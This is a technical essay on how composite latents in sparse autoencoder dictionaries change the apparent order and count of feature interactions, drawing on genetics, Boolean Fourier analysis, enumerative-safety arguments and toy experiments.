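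The third dictionary uses exclusive coding, the kind that lowers the sparsity penalty. Here the first-order weights are unique. Only one latent is active at a time, so each weight is simply the response to one kind of input, and products of different latents are always zero. Replacing $b'$ by $b - c$ and $s'$ by $s - c$ shows where the weight of 6 comes from:

$$(b - c) + 2(s - c) + 6c = b + 2s + 3c .$$

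The composite has taken over the weights of the two atomic latents that it switches off, in addition to the 3 for the interaction. One can recover the interaction by subtracting them again:

$$6 - 1 - 2 = 3 .$$

Exclusive coding keeps the interaction but expresses it as a contrast between first-order weights. If blue and square had acted independently, the composite would have had a weight of 3 and the contrast would have been zero. The response has order one in this dictionary either way, as would any other response, because each combination of features has its own latent and weight. O'Donnell uses the same device to show that an expansion always exists. He takes an expression for each input pattern that equals 1 on that pattern and 0 elsewhere, and multiplies it by the response to that pattern. For two features, these expressions include $b(1-s)$, $(1-b)s$ and $bs$, which are the three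 exclusive latents.

A low order in a dictionary with exclusive composites is therefore not evidence that the underlying features act independently. Independence has to be judged from the contrast, which in a real SAE must compare whole effects, meaning weight times activation. For example, if the composite's decoder direction has length one, its activation on a blue square is $\sqrt2$ and its weight per unit of activation is $6/\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$. Subtracting 1 and 2 from that weight gives 1.24, but the correct contrast is $6 - 1 - 2 = 3$.

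Measuring the interaction also requires knowing which latents to compare. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes has no latent for blue alone, so the contrast needs four composites. It is the weight of "blue square", minus the weights of "blue circle" and "red square", plus the weight of "red circle". This calculation gave the surplus of 3 in the earlier example.

### Reference points in genetics

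The contrast is standard in genetics, where an interaction between mutations is known as epistasis. *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems* defines it for two mutations $i$ and $j$ as

$$\Delta\Delta F_{ij} = \Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j ,$$

where $\Delta F_i$ is the change in some trait when only mutation $i$ is present and $\Delta F_{ij}$ is the change when both are. With changes of 6, 1 and 2 this gives the 3 from above. A table of single and double mutants is in effect an exclusive coding, since an organism with both mutations gets an entry of its own. Nobody takes this to mean that double mutants involve no interaction.

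Geneticists have also found that the size of an effect depends on how mutations are coded. Poelwijk and colleagues compared two conventions. Biochemists usually measure every mutation's effect from one reference, the natural or "wild-type" protein, which corresponds to coding a mutation as 0 or 1. The other convention averages each effect over all combinations of the other mutations, which corresponds (up to constant factors) to coding a mutation as $-1$ or $+1$.

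Poelwijk and colleagues applied both conventions to eight measurements of how tightly part of a protein binds its target, with two possible mutations in the protein and one in the target. In the wild-type protein, the mutation in the target raised the binding energy by 2.22 kilocalories per mole, which means weaker binding. Averaged over all backgrounds, it lowered the energy by 0.41, because it shifted the energy by about $-0.1$, $-1.5$ and $-2.2$ when one or both of the protein's mutations were present. The three-way interaction was 1.67 under both conventions, because at the highest order there are no other mutations to average over.

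The contrast was sharper in a second dataset, which covered four mutations in a potassium channel. Averaging reduced the mean size of a single mutation's effect from 6.94 to 1.63 but left the four-way interaction unchanged at 19.07.

The blue square behaves in the same way. Let $x_b = 1 - 2b$ and $x_s = 1 - 2s$, so that each variable is $+1$ if its feature is absent and $-1$ if it is present. The response with weights 1, 2 and 3 becomes

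$$f = 2.25 - 1.25\,x_b - 1.75\,x_s + 0.75\,x_b x_s .$$

Blue adds 1 to the response if the input isn't square and 4 if it is, so its average effect is 2.5. This is twice the 1.25 in the formula, because $x_b$ changes by 2. The interaction is four times 0.75, which is 3 as before. The order is still two, because each new variable is only a rescaled version of one old variable and so can't merge two of them.

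The genetic precedent therefore supports only part of the claim about dictionaries. In genetics, changing the reference can alter the lower-order effects and even reverse their sign, but it does not change the highest order. A composite latent can change the highest order because it combines several features in one variable.

Poelwijk and colleagues warn that one has to say what independent effects would look like before calling something an interaction. This applies to any dictionary. It is natural to expect independent effects to add for free energies, but not for many other traits. If the four responses were 1, 2, 3 and 6, the surplus would be $6 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 2$, but the logarithms of the responses would add exactly, because $6 = 2 \times 3$. An interaction in a model's probabilities can likewise disappear in its log-probabilities, even though the latents are the same.

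### XOR and the precedent in Boolean analysis

So far the new latents have only lowered the order. They can also raise it. Let $z$ be 1 if the input is blue or square but not both, an operation known as exclusive or, or XOR. In terms of the atomic features,

$$z = b + s - 2bs .$$

A response that equals $z$ has order two in the atomic dictionary and order one in a dictionary that has a latent for $z$. But suppose that this dictionary contains only $z$ and $s$. It can still distinguish all four inputs, so it has lost no information. A response to plain "blue", however, is now

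$$b = z + s - 2zs ,$$

which has order two. What was a first-order effect has become an interaction.

The response with weights 1, 2 and 3 has order two in every dictionary made of two of these three variables. With $z$ and $s$ it is $z + 6s - 5zs$, and with $b$ and $z$ it is $6b + 2z - 7bz$. The interaction weights of 3, $-5$ and $-7$ look unrelated until one switches to variables of $\pm1$. XOR is then ordinary multiplication, $x_z = x_b x_s$, which also means that $x_b = x_z x_s$. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

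$$f = 2.25 + 0.75\,x_z - 1.75\,x_s - 1.25\,x_z x_s .$$

These are the same four numbers as before, attached to different products. Four times $-1.25$ is $-5$. In the remaining dictionary, the product has a coefficient of $-1.75$, and four times that is $-7$.

This is a small case of a general result. The weights in a $\pm1$ expansion are known as Fourier coefficients. O'Donnell sets as an exercise the proof that an invertible linear change of variables only moves these coefficients to new products. "Linear" here refers to arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1, where $1 + 1 = 0$ and addition is the same as XOR. *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials* (2015) states one consequence, that such a change preserves the number of non-zero coefficients. It needn't preserve the degree, because a coefficient can move from a product of two variables to a single variable. A response equal to $z$ has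 two non-zero coefficients in either dictionary,

$$z = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,x_b x_s = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,x_z ,$$

but its degree falls from two to one.

Whether the number of terms is conserved also depends on the coding. With variables of 0 and 1, the same response has three terms in the atomic dictionary, $b + s - 2bs$, and one in the other. In arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, the response is $b + s$, which contains no interaction. Ordinary addition is the relevant kind for an SAE because its decoder sums the latents' contributions as real numbers.

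O'Donnell also discusses decision trees, which check one input at a time and use the earlier results to choose the next. If a tree never takes more than $k$ steps, the function it computes has degree at most $k$. This bound can fail if a single step can check a parity, that is, whether an odd number of the features in some set is present. One such check on $n$ features computes a function of degree $n$. As with latents, the number of steps looks small because each step combines several features.

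The Boolean result is a stronger precedent than the genetic one because in the Boolean case the highest order itself changes, although no information is lost. It still doesn't fully cover composite latents, because "blue square" is the product $bs$, which isn't linear even in XOR arithmetic, and adding it to a dictionary increases the number of variables. The rule that the number of non-zero coefficients stays the same therefore doesn't apply to dictionaries with composites.

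An XOR latent is also harder for an SAE to learn than a composite one. A single ReLU latent that reads off the amounts of blue and square can't compute $z$. For the latent to be 0 when neither feature is present, its constant must be zero or negative. For it to equal 1 for each feature alone, each weight must then be at least 1, so its value on a blue square is at least 2 when it should be 0. An XOR latent is possible if the network has already computed the XOR and stored it along a separate direction. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work suggesting that networks can do this for sparse features and seem to do it in practice. Even without such a direction, XOR is easy to compute from an exclusive dictionary, because $z = b' + s'$.

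### Composites inside larger interactions

A composite latent can interact with other latents. Suppose a network responds only to large blue squares, and let $g$ be 1 if the shape is large. With atomic latents, the response is proportional to $bsg$, which has order three. With a composite $c = bs$, it is proportional to $cg$, which has order two. A researcher who tests pairs of latents while everything else is absent would find the effect in the dictionary with the composite but miss it in the atomic one.

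An order measured among latents therefore says little about atomic features unless one knows which features each latent combines. One can't just add up their numbers either. An interaction between "blue square" and "large blue" involves four features if one counts blue twice, but the product is

$$(bs)(gb) = bsg ,$$

so its atomic order is three. (How such conversions change the totals for a large set of features is a separate calculation.)

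### A composite latent without an interaction

The existence of a "blue square" latent doesn't imply that blue and square interact. Suppose that the activation vector for a blue square is just $v_b + v_s$, the sum of the two atomic directions, and that the later part of the network computes the response as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. This is a linear readout, $f = \langle r, x\rangle$ for some fixed vector $r$. Then

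$$\langle r,\, v_b + v_s\rangle = \langle r, v_b\rangle + \langle r, v_s\rangle ,$$

so the effect of both features together always equals the sum of their separate effects. Training may nevertheless produce an exclusive composite latent, since that lowers the sparsity penalty.

An interaction needs a nonlinear step, which can come before or after the layer on which the SAE was trained. The following table compares the possibilities for an exclusive dictionary. The readout is assumed to give 1 for $v_b$ and 2 for $v_s$. In the last row, earlier layers have added a direction $u$ whenever blue and square occur together, and the readout gives 3 for $u$.

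| Activation vector for a blue square | Later computation | Effect of the composite | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_b + v_s$ | linear readout | 3 | 0 |
| $v_b + v_s$ | linear readout plus $3\,\mathrm{relu}(b + s - 1)$ | 6 | 3 |
| $v_b + v_s + u$ | linear readout | 6 | 3 |

In the second row, the activation vector contains only blue and square, and a later unit detects that both are present. In the third row, the network has already detected the combination, and the later computation only reads the result. The latents have the same effects in both rows, so we can't tell from those effects where the interaction arises.

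The decoder directions can help distinguish the third row from the first two. Subtracting the atomic directions, scaled to the right lengths, from the composite's direction should leave nothing in the first two rows and $u$ in the third. A remainder isn't conclusive, though, because the composite's direction may include some of the direction for "large" if most blue squares in the data happen to be large.

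The second coding, in which the atomic latents keep firing beside the composite, makes most sense for the third row, because the three latents can represent $v_b$, $v_s$ and $u$ and reconstruct the vector exactly. In the other two rows, "blue" and "square" already reconstruct the whole vector, so a composite that also fired would add an error to the reconstruction unless the atomic latents fired more weakly to compensate.

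### Directions that the network stores for pairs

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a way in which a network could come to have a separate direction for every pair of features. It belongs to a family of proposals for binding, which means representing that certain features belong together. Suppose that one vector $x$ describes an object's colour and another vector $y$ its shape. Their outer product $xy^T$ is a table that contains the product of every entry of $x$ with every entry of $y$. If $x$ and $y$ are the sums $\sum_i a_i v_i$ and $\sum_j b_j v_j$ over $m$ feature directions, then

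$$xy^T = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i v_j^T .$$

The table for vectors of $n$ numbers has $n^2$ entries, too many for a layer of the original width. Proposals of this kind therefore apply a projection $\pi$ that compresses the table to $n$ numbers. The result is a sum of vectors $\pi(v_i v_j^T)$, each with strength $a_i b_j$. There are now up to $m^2$ directions instead of $m$, so 1,000 features could produce a million directions.

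The strengths $a_i b_j$ are the same kind of product as $bs$ in the expansion. A linear readout of this representation can give every pair its own effect, which has order two in the atomic features and order one in the pairs. The pair directions are also more than sums of atomic ones, which can't distinguish a blue square with a red circle from a blue circle with a red square. The outer products for these two pictures differ by

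$$(v_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{red}})(v_{\text{square}} - v_{\text{circle}})^T ,$$

which is not zero, so the network could tell them apart as long as the projection preserves the difference. A dictionary with a latent for "blue square" would then correspond to something in the network, and replacing that latent by "blue" and "square" would lose information.

Wattenberg and Viégas also consider a form of binding that doesn't have this effect, which multiplies each vector by its own matrix and adds the results, $Ax + By$. This produces up to $2m$ directions, one for each feature in each position, but no products. The colour and the shape still contribute separately to a linear readout, and their interaction has to arise in a later step.

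Leask and colleagues cite Wattenberg and Viégas for the prediction that the sparsity penalty leads to composite latents, but Wattenberg and Viégas's argument is about binding. They write in the main text that combinations of features could multiply the directions in the network, without appealing to a sparsity penalty, and their appendix only discusses the meaning of the word "feature". The difference affects how one interprets a composite latent. If the penalty produced the latent, a different training method might separate it into atomic latents without any loss. But if the network itself stores the pair, even a perfect training method should find it.

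Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They give little evidence that real networks use outer products, and they note that these mechanisms don't obviously fit modern architectures. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found largely negative results. There are some signs of such structure in recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one step at a time.

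If networks do store pairs in this way, many pairs may be too rare for a dictionary to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a dataset might contain enough examples of "inspiring" and of "architecture" for an SAE to find both, but too few of "inspiring architecture" for it to find the combination. The same could happen to blue squares in the third row of the table above. A dictionary with latents for $v_b$ and $v_s$ but none for $u$ would reconstruct the vector as $v_b + v_s$, and the readout would give 3 instead of the 6 it gives for the original vector. The interaction would then not appear in the latents as either a product or a contrast, but only as part of the reconstruction error.

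## Counting interactions of each order

The main reason to count interactions is that some AI safety researchers hope to show that a network is safe by listing everything it represents. In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought that being able to go through all its features would be a large step towards that. With a complete list, researchers could say that certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation) don't exist anywhere in the network. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

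They added in a footnote that listing the features isn't quite enough. A model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so the existence of a deception feature proves little. A more useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which is a claim about how features combine.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this aim "enumerative safety" and describes it as an "ambitious dream". In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over", but called the idea vague and highly speculative. Smith pointed out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the strategy of checking every feature relies on some version of that hypothesis.

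A list of features is attractive because it can be short. A few weeks before *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah argued that if features combine freely, people can understand a representation through a number of features that grows only linearly, even though the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. This saves work only if the effect of a combination follows from the effects of its features. Otherwise the combinations must be listed too, and the list may become too long to check.

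### Four attributes with ten values each

Suppose every input has a colour, a shape, a size and a texture, each attribute has ten possible values, and all 10,000 combinations occur. The network gives each input a score. Three dictionaries can describe the inputs, and in all of them an active latent has an activation value of 1. The atomic dictionary has one latent for each attribute value. The paired dictionary has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, and one for each combination of size and texture. The fully merged dictionary has one latent for each input.

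| | Atomic | Paired | Fully merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 40 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Pairs that can occur | 600 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Triples that can occur | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadruples that can occur | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The atomic dictionary has 600 pairs because there are six ways to choose two attributes and 100 combinations of values for each choice. The table leaves out pairs such as red and blue because two colours never occur together. The network can still have interactions after full merging, even though the table shows none.

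The number of free parameters gives a different picture. Exactly one colour latent is active on every input, so one can add 5 to the weight of every colour and subtract 5 from the constant without changing any score. Only nine of the ten colour weights are therefore free once the constant has its own parameter. One can deal with this by choosing a reference colour and giving it a weight of zero. For two attributes, the same reasoning leaves $9 \times 9 = 81$ free interaction weights out of 100. The totals are:

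| Order | Atomic | Paired | Fully merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 36 | 198 | 9,999 |
| Two | 486 | 9,801 | 0 |
| Three | 2,916 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 6,561 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total has to be 10,000, because there are 10,000 inputs and each could have any score. As a formula,

$$(1 + 9)^4 = (1 + 99)^2 = 1 + 9{,}999 = 10^4 .$$

Merging only moves parameters from one order to another. Of the 198 first-order parameters in the paired dictionary, 36 are the effects of single attributes from the atomic dictionary. The other 162 were second-order interactions there, 81 between colour and shape and 81 between size and texture. The atomic dictionary's remaining 324 second-order parameters stay second-order, and all its third- and fourth-order parameters become second-order, for a total of 9,801. Merging therefore lowers the order of the description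 but makes the dictionary larger.

### How merging affects the work of checking

A list of features works best when the four attributes don't interact. In that case, 37 parameters describe the network completely, and the input with the highest-weighted colour, shape, size and texture gets the highest score. Someone who wants to prove that no input scores above some limit therefore only needs to look at 40 latents.

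If pairs of attributes interact but there are no interactions of higher order, 523 parameters suffice. That is still far fewer than 10,000, but one can no longer choose the best colour without considering the shape, size and texture.

The fully merged dictionary has no interactions to consider, but the checker has to go through 10,000 latents. Each latent stands for one input, so this takes as many checks as running the network on every input, which the list of features was supposed to make unnecessary. Even if the attributes don't interact at all, the dictionary still has 10,000 weights, and the checker has to compare them to discover that 37 numbers would have been enough.

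The paired dictionary is useful when colour interacts only with shape, and size only with texture. In that case, 199 parameters describe the network, and the highest score can be worked out from 200 latents. Composite latents can therefore make a network easier to check, provided they combine the features that interact.

Olah also considered that there might be too many features to understand, and hoped they would turn out to be organised, like the entries in a large database. One of his examples is a family of neurons that each respond to a certain token in a certain language. Like the coloured shapes, this family has two variables. Twenty words (ten colours and ten shapes) are enough to name a hundred coloured shapes, but describing their effects takes a hundred numbers in general, and only 19 if colour and shape don't interact. Grouping latents into a family can therefore shorten the list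 of latents without shortening the list of their effects.

### Counting only the effects that are not zero

Most of the 10,000 parameters could be zero in a particular network, so it seems natural to count only the others. But merging can also raise this number. Let the score be 1 for inputs that are blue and large, and 0 for all others. With $b$ for "blue" and $g$ for "large", the atomic dictionary needs a single interaction, $bg$. Now merge colour with shape and leave size and texture alone. There is no latent for "blue" any more, only latents $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ for the ten blue shapes, and

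$$bg = (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{10})\,g = c_1 g + c_2 g + \dots + c_{10}\, g .$$

The one interaction has become ten, all with the same weight. If the network responds to blue squares instead, the atomic dictionary again needs one interaction, but the merged dictionary needs none because it has a latent for blue squares.

The next table gives the smallest number of terms for several such responses. Each response is 1 if all the listed features are present and 0 otherwise.

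| Features that produce the response | Atomic | Colour and shape merged | Paired | Fully merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 single | 10 singles | 10 singles | 1,000 singles |
| Blue, large | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 100 singles |
| Blue, square | 1 pair | 1 single | 1 single | 100 singles |
| Blue, square, large | 1 triple | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 10 singles |
| Blue, square, large, rough | 1 quadruple | 1 triple | 1 pair | 1 single |

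Merging helps when an effect involves exactly the features that the new latent combines. An effect that involves only some of them must be repeated for every value of the others. The largest increase in the table is for "blue", which is one effect in the atomic dictionary and a thousand after merging.

If the weights were known exactly, a researcher could easily notice that ten interactions have the same weight and describe them as one. But the ten estimates from a trained dictionary would differ somewhat, and some of the blue shapes might be too rare to measure.

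Even for a fixed dictionary, the number of non-zero effects depends on the convention for the weights. The table uses the shortest formula for each response. If blue and large happen to be the reference values, their latents have no weights of their own and the same response requires

$$bg = \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{9} b_i\Big)\Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{9} g_j\Big),$$

where $b_i$ and $g_j$ are the other colours and sizes. Multiplied out, this has 81 pairs, 18 single effects and a constant. The averaging convention from genetics gives a third answer. Every combination of a colour and a size now has a non-zero interaction: 0.81 for blue and large, $-0.09$ for the 18 combinations that include only one of them, and 0.01 for the other 81. Depending on whether one ignores effects below 0.5, below 0.05 or only those equal to zero, the count is 1, 19 or 100.

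### Possible pairs, co-active pairs and pairs with an effect

A dictionary with $m$ latents has $m(m-1)/2$ possible pairs. This number is easy to compute but says little about what happens in the network. Many of the pairs may never be active together (co-active), and many of those that are may have no joint effect. The four-attribute example shows how far the numbers can differ:

| | Atomic | Paired | Fully merged |
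|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs of latents | 780 | 19,900 | 49,995,000 |
| Pairs that are co-active on some input | 600 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Pairs that are active on any one input | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs with an effect, if the network responds to large blue things | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The fully merged dictionary has by far the most possible pairs, yet no two of its latents are ever active together.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model from Anthropic. The largest dictionary has 33,554,432 latents (usually rounded to 34 million). These form about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ possible pairs and $6 \times 10^{21}$ possible triples, far too many for anyone to inspect individually.

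Most of these pairs include a latent that rarely or never fires. About 65 per cent of the latents did not fire on any of 10 million tokens. The remaining 35 per cent form about $7 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, an eighth of the original number.

The number of active pairs on a single input is manageable. An input with 100 active latents has 4,950 active pairs. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and 300 latents form 44,850 pairs. If each of the 10 million tokens had 300 active latents and no pair occurred twice, the sample would contain about $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ different pairs, less than 0.1 per cent of the possible ones. At that rate, it would take more than 12 billion tokens for every possible pair to occur once.

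The number of co-active pairs thus depends on how much text one examines. Checking the pairs in a sample isn't enough for a safety argument, because the sample might lack a dangerous combination. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about methods that explain a network only on a narrow range of inputs. They wanted explanations that hold for all the inputs the network was trained on and for unfamiliar ones.

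Whether a co-active pair has an effect is a separate question. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on reconstruction in *PolySAE*. An ordinary SAE adds up the contributions of its latents, so it needs a separate latent for "Starbucks" to distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee. PolySAE's decoder can also add directions for pairs and triples of active latents. They found almost no correlation ($r = 0.06$) between the strength of these learned interactions and how often the latents fire together, which is a reason not to use co-activity as a stand-in for interaction. But part of this result may come from the design, which assigns an interaction to every pair, including those that are never co-active. The interactions also concern the reconstruction of the activation vector, which isn't the same as an effect on the model's output, although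 Koromilas and colleagues report that the interaction directions can steer the output too.

The same design shows that a large number of interaction terms can have few free parameters. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 numbers, and a dictionary with 49,152 latents has about 1.2 billion possible pairs, so a separate direction for every pair would take more than 900 billion numbers. Koromilas and colleagues instead build all the pair directions from a small set of shared ones, typically 64, and in GPT-2 Small their interaction terms add only about 3 per cent to the SAE's parameters. If interactions in real networks share structure in this way, there is much less to understand than one would expect from the number of interacting pairs.

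Ma and colleagues measured interactions through the model's behaviour. Sixteen latents form 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets. For each prompt, they tested 384 random subsets, fitted their formulas to 256 of them and used the other 128 to check the predictions. The first-order formula has 17 coefficients, and the one with pairs has 137. Including the pairs improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. To check that this wasn't just due to the extra coefficients, they replaced the 120 pairs with 120 random triples. The pairs did better in all 18 cases.

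Interactions mattered much more when Ma and colleagues added 16 published steering directions to the activations of Llama-3.1 8B and measured its responses to a set of exam questions. The separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and including pairwise interactions still left 39 per cent unexplained. Separate effects that give good predictions on ordinary prompts may therefore not do so for other interventions.

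We can't tell from these results how many of the 120 pairs have an effect. The measure adds up squared effects, so one strong pair can contribute as much as many weak ones. It also averages each pair's effect over the states of the other latents. If a pair adds 3 when a third latent is on and subtracts 3 when it is off, and the third latent is on half the time, the average is zero and the whole effect counts as third-order. The estimates are also inexact. The share of variation left after including pairs changed by about 21 per cent when the fit used 256 subsets instead of 224, and Ma and colleagues warn against reading it as a precise value.

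### What a count must specify

To interpret a count of a layer's pairwise interactions, such as 50,000, a reader has to know the dictionary and its size. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The largest has about a thousand times as many possible pairs as the smallest. Leask and colleagues regard the choice of size as subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task, so a count of interactions partly reflects that choice.

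We also need to know whether the atomic latents switch off when a composite latent is active, because this can change the weights and even the order of the interaction. The choice between reference values and averages matters too, as we saw with the response to large blue things.

The measured size of an interaction also depends on the range of inputs and how often each occurs. In the earlier response, blue and square have weights 1 and 2, and their interaction has weight 3. Suppose the two features are independent. If each is present on half of the inputs, the interaction accounts for about 11 per cent of the variance of the response. If each is present on 90 per cent, the interaction's share falls to about 2 per cent, although its weight is still 3. For interventions such as those of Ma and colleagues, the corresponding choice is how often to leave each latent on.

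Counting effects requires a threshold and a scale, such as probabilities or log-probabilities. It also helps to know how well the dictionary reconstructs the activation vectors. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so the rest could involve interactions that no count of latents would include.

The function that the network computes doesn't depend on any of these choices. In the four-attribute example, the 10,000 scores and their maximum are the same for every dictionary. The contrast between four particular inputs is also the same, because it only involves their scores. One still has to choose the inputs, perhaps using "blue" and "square", but the calculation doesn't use a dictionary. Such quantities are harder to obtain for a language model, because nobody can run it on every possible text, and for two given properties there may be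 no four texts that differ only in those properties.

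## Experiments on toy data with known features

With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can compare those features directly with the latents an SAE learns. Anders and colleagues did this in March 2024 to test Till's argument that the sparsity penalty favours composite latents. Their SAEs learned composites, but commenters objected that the composites described the data better than the features the experimenters intended.

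### Two colours and two shapes

The data has two sets of two features, and every input contains one feature from each set. The idea came from Olah's coloured shapes, so the first set can stand for "blue" and "red" and the second for "square" and "circle". Each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Each feature's size is a random number between 0 and 1. In one version of the data, the two features of an input always have the same size, and in another their sizes are independent.

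A small network first compresses the four numbers into a two-dimensional activation vector and then has to recover them from that vector. It learned to store blue and red in opposite directions along one line, and square and circle in opposite directions along a second line at right angles to the first. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs with four latents on the activation vectors rather than on the features themselves. They tried five learning rates and five penalty weights, with five SAEs for each setting.

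When both features had the same size, most latents pointed between a colour and a shape. In the setting that Anders and colleagues show in detail, only one of the five SAEs had any latent for an original feature. When the sizes were independent, the composites became cleaner, and almost every setting produced them. A few SAEs with a high learning rate and a low penalty learned original features, but others trained in the same way reached a lower loss with composites.

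Colours and shapes never occur separately in this data, so composites are a natural way to represent it. Anders and colleagues therefore made a second version in which 75 per cent of the inputs contain only one feature. SAEs trained on this version found the original features more often, but not reliably, and there was no clear trend with the learning rate or the penalty weight.

Till had suggested adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Anders and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty, and neither helped. The first averaged the cosine similarities. The four diagonals make the same angles with each other as the four original directions do, so this penalty is equal for both sets.

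The second version averaged the absolute values, which sometimes made two latents collapse onto one direction. A collapsed latent has cosine similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, so the absolute values add up to 1. To reach the unused direction, it would have to pass a point at 45, 45 and 135 degrees from them, where the sum is about 2.12, so training leaves it where it is. The penalty would be no lower at the unused direction anyway, because it treats opposite directions, such as blue and red, the same as duplicates.

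### The objection about the diagonals

A commenter named Lawrence pointed out that the penalty should favour the diagonals in this data, for the same reason that it favours a "blue square" latent. If both sizes are $A$, L1 falls from $2A$ to $\sqrt2\,A$. For unequal sizes, a blue square is the point $(b, s)$ on a graph whose axes are blue and square. Latents along the axes have an L1 of $b + s$. Latents along the diagonals have activations of $(b+s)/\sqrt2$ and $|b-s|/\sqrt2$, which add up to $\sqrt2$ times the larger of the two sizes.

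Lawrence also called the diagonals the principal components of the data, meaning the directions in which it varies most. Strictly speaking, this is wrong, because both datasets vary equally in every direction, but the argument about L1 doesn't depend on this claim.

Anders accepted the criticism that the first dataset's true features were not the ones assumed in the experiment, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. Anders would have preferred to start with the second dataset, where the result was more surprising, and in retrospect doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

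The same calculation can be extended to the other datasets. It assumes that the network stores all four features at equal length and that both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly.

| Inputs | Average L1, original features | Average L1, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal sizes | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a pair, independent sizes | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75 per cent single features, independent sizes | 0.63 | 0.77 |

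In the last row, the penalty is lower for the original features. If the assumptions hold, SAEs that still learned composites there had missed a better solution, so the result with 75 per cent single features is evidence of a training problem rather than a bad penalty. This agrees with Till's comment that few SAEs had come close to the best solution for the first dataset. The first two rows also suggest a training problem. The diagonals reduce the penalty much less with independent sizes than with equal ones, yet the SAEs found them more consistently, so the size of the reduction can't fully explain what the SAEs learned.

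### What the data can identify

Another commenter, Ali, argued that no change to the loss would help, because a different choice of features could have produced the same data. An SAE is trained only on the activation vectors, which don't show which features the experimenters chose. The argument holds for the dataset with equal sizes. Its points lie along four rays, and four features that occur one at a time would produce the same points as two colours and two shapes.

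With independent sizes, however, the data contains information about the original features. The points evenly fill a square whose sides are parallel to the two original lines, so the position along one line is independent of the position along the other. Positions along the diagonals are not independent, because a point in a corner of the square is as far out as possible on one diagonal and must be at zero on the other. A method that searches for independent coordinates could therefore recover the colours and shapes, whereas an L1 penalty is slightly lower for the diagonals.

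Whether data can identify atomic features depends on the data and on the principle used to choose among descriptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which two features always occur together and no method that only learns to reconstruct the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Separating them is easier when some inputs contain only one feature. Under the assumptions of the table, the average L1 is lower for the original features once such inputs make up more than about 22 per cent of the data if feature sizes are independent, or about 59 per cent if they are equal.

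Ali also thought that learning rotated features might not be so bad, since the SAE had still found four directions and lost nothing. In this small example, the original features can easily be recovered by adding and subtracting composites. Anders replied that this is unlikely to be as easy in language models. If a dictionary has separate latents for "the" in three kinds of context, nobody knows how to recover a general feature for "the" from them, or whether the model has one.

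The size of the example also matters, because two colours and two shapes give only four combinations, as many as there are features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to find the original features in larger sets, where each combination is rare. A commenter mentioned an earlier experiment by Lee Sharkey and others, with many more features, in which some settings had worked perfectly. Anders noted that its scores were mostly averages over all features, so they could hide a failure on a few strongly correlated ones.

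### A composite for two independent features

*Broken Latents* (December 2024) reports a cleaner test. Its data has four orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature has size 1 and occurs independently on 20 per cent of the inputs, so many inputs contain a single feature, and features occur together only by chance. The SAE has eight latents, twice as many as it needs.

The standard SAE learned a latent for each feature and a composite latent for two of them. When those two features occurred together, only the composite was active. Till had predicted this exclusive coding, and it appeared even though the features were independent. Of the remaining three latents, one was a duplicate and two never fired.

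The saving from this composite is small. Two given features occur together on 4 per cent of the inputs, and the composite lowers L1 by 0.59 on each of these, which is about 3 per cent of the average L1. The three spare latents could have lowered L1 further as composites for other pairs, but they didn't, which is another sign that training doesn't always reach the lowest loss. The experiment shows that an SAE can learn a composite for independent features, but not how often this happens.

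The researchers then repeated the experiment with a tied SAE, in which each latent must use the same direction for encoding and decoding. It learned exactly one latent for each feature, and the other four died. Tying helps because exclusive coding needs different directions for encoding and decoding. Its "blue" latent, $\mathrm{relu}(b - s)$, reads the direction for blue minus the direction for square but contributes pure blue to the reconstruction. A tied latent can't do both, so the atomic latents stay active on a blue square and a composite has no advantage.

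### Feature absorption

Composite latents are easy to confuse with feature absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another. Anything navy is also blue, for example, while a blue thing need not be square. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a latent for words starting with "S" did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included part of the direction for "starts with S".

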